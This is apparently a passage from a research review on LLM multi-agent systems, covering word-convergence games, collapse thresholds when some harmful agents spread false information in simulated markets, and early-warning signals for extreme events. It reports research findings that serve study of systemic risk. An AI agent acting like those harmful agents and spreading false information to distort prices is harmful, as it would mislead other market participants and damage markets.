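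*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) reports some evidence that models from different companies behave differently in groups. Pairs of agents repeatedly chose between two words and scored points if they matched, so groups tended to settle on one word. When the words were "her" and "his", groups of Qwen or Phi agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o or Llama agents settled on "his", even though individual agents of all four models had shown nearly the same preferences at the start. Two banks using different models might therefore end up on opposite sides of a trade even if tests of single agents had shown no difference.

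However, every group in this study used only one model, so the result shows that models can differ, but not that a mixed group would be stable. In the *Machine Spirits* market, for example, mixing models did not reliably prevent bubbles.

### Does a larger population make collapse more likely?

Flint and colleagues also studied how group size affects the outcome. To simulate large groups with less computation, they recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible recent history, then ran the game with those probabilities. In small groups, a lucky early lead could decide which word won. Luck mattered less in larger groups, and above a certain size, a group that reached agreement always chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

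This suggests a different kind of warning for large groups of identical agents. A supervisor could test one copy of a model in many situations and calculate what a crowd of copies would do, instead of waiting for statistical signs in a market. A single question would not be enough, because for one pair of words, a lone Llama agent preferred one option while groups of six or more settled on the other.

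*WolfSociety* (Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied collapse directly in a simulated market with 100 to 2,000 agents. A few harmful agents spread false information to push up a price. Over 30 days, the other agents received messages through a social network, traded, and saw the resulting prices. A run counted as a collapse if the false information spread widely while either the price was badly distorted or trading became very difficult.

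With 100 agents, the chance of collapse reached 50% when 4.7% of them, or about five agents, were harmful. With 2,000 agents, the same chance required 2.2%, or 44 agents. A fixed number of harmful agents did less damage in a larger market, but the number needed for a 50% chance of collapse grew more slowly than the market did. A regulator who tested a small market and assumed the same percentage would be safe in a larger one would underestimate the risk.

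The chance of collapse also rose abruptly. Where the researchers could measure the change, it went from 10% to 90% as the harmful share grew by 1.3 to 2.8 percentage points. But a continuous measure of how bad each run became rose smoothly over the same range, so a supervisor who recorded near misses would learn more than one who only counted collapses.

Zhang and colleagues also doubled the average number of connections in the network, which lowered the harmful share needed for collapse by 1.7 percentage points. Making agents more willing to follow what they heard had no clear effect on that share, even though it changed their individual decisions. This suggests that the number of agents who see a published warning indicator may matter more than how strongly each one reacts. The comparison is loose, because a published indicator reaches everyone at once, while these messages passed from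 agent to agent.

The results are weaker evidence about LLM agents than the set-up suggests, because most of the agents followed programmed rules and a version with no LLMs produced a similar pattern. That version covered markets of up to 1,000 agents, but its results were too uncertain to rule out that market size had no effect. The type of manipulation also mattered. When harmful agents placed false trades to make the market look busy, it did not collapse even when they made up 12% of all agents.

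### Whether there is a slow signal to change

All three hypotheses assume that danger builds gradually. Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested how early the causes of extreme events appear in three simulations with LLM agents. They reran each simulation many times with some of the agents' actions replaced by safe ones, and used the changes in risk to attribute a share of the risk to each action. They then found the moment by which the agents' actions had produced 90% of the risk needed for the event.

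In an economic simulation, the causes of the event appeared early. With GPT-4o mini, about 70% of the time before the event still remained on average. In a simulated stock market, only 2.5% remained with the same model, and in a social network almost none remained with any model. A slow indicator might therefore be useful in the economic simulation, but the other two systems may have no gradual signal for agents to erase or amplify. These results depend on which actions the researchers counted as safe, and they don't show whether autocorrelation would reveal the causes.

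Tang and colleagues mention autocorrelation as a way to judge how likely an extreme event is, but they did not show it to their agents. The AI agents in the other studies described here did not see it either, so there is no direct evidence for choosing among the three hypotheses.

A simulated market could provide that evidence, because researchers would control a and could make the system weaken at a known rate. They could show agents the current autocorrelation in some runs, hide it in others, and show a random number in the rest, in case any figure labelled as a warning has the same effect. If agents erased the signature, readings would be lower at the same value of a when agents saw the true indicator. If they amplified it, the market would tip at a lower value of a. To test for imitation, researchers would keep a constant and check whether the reading rose only when agents could see it.
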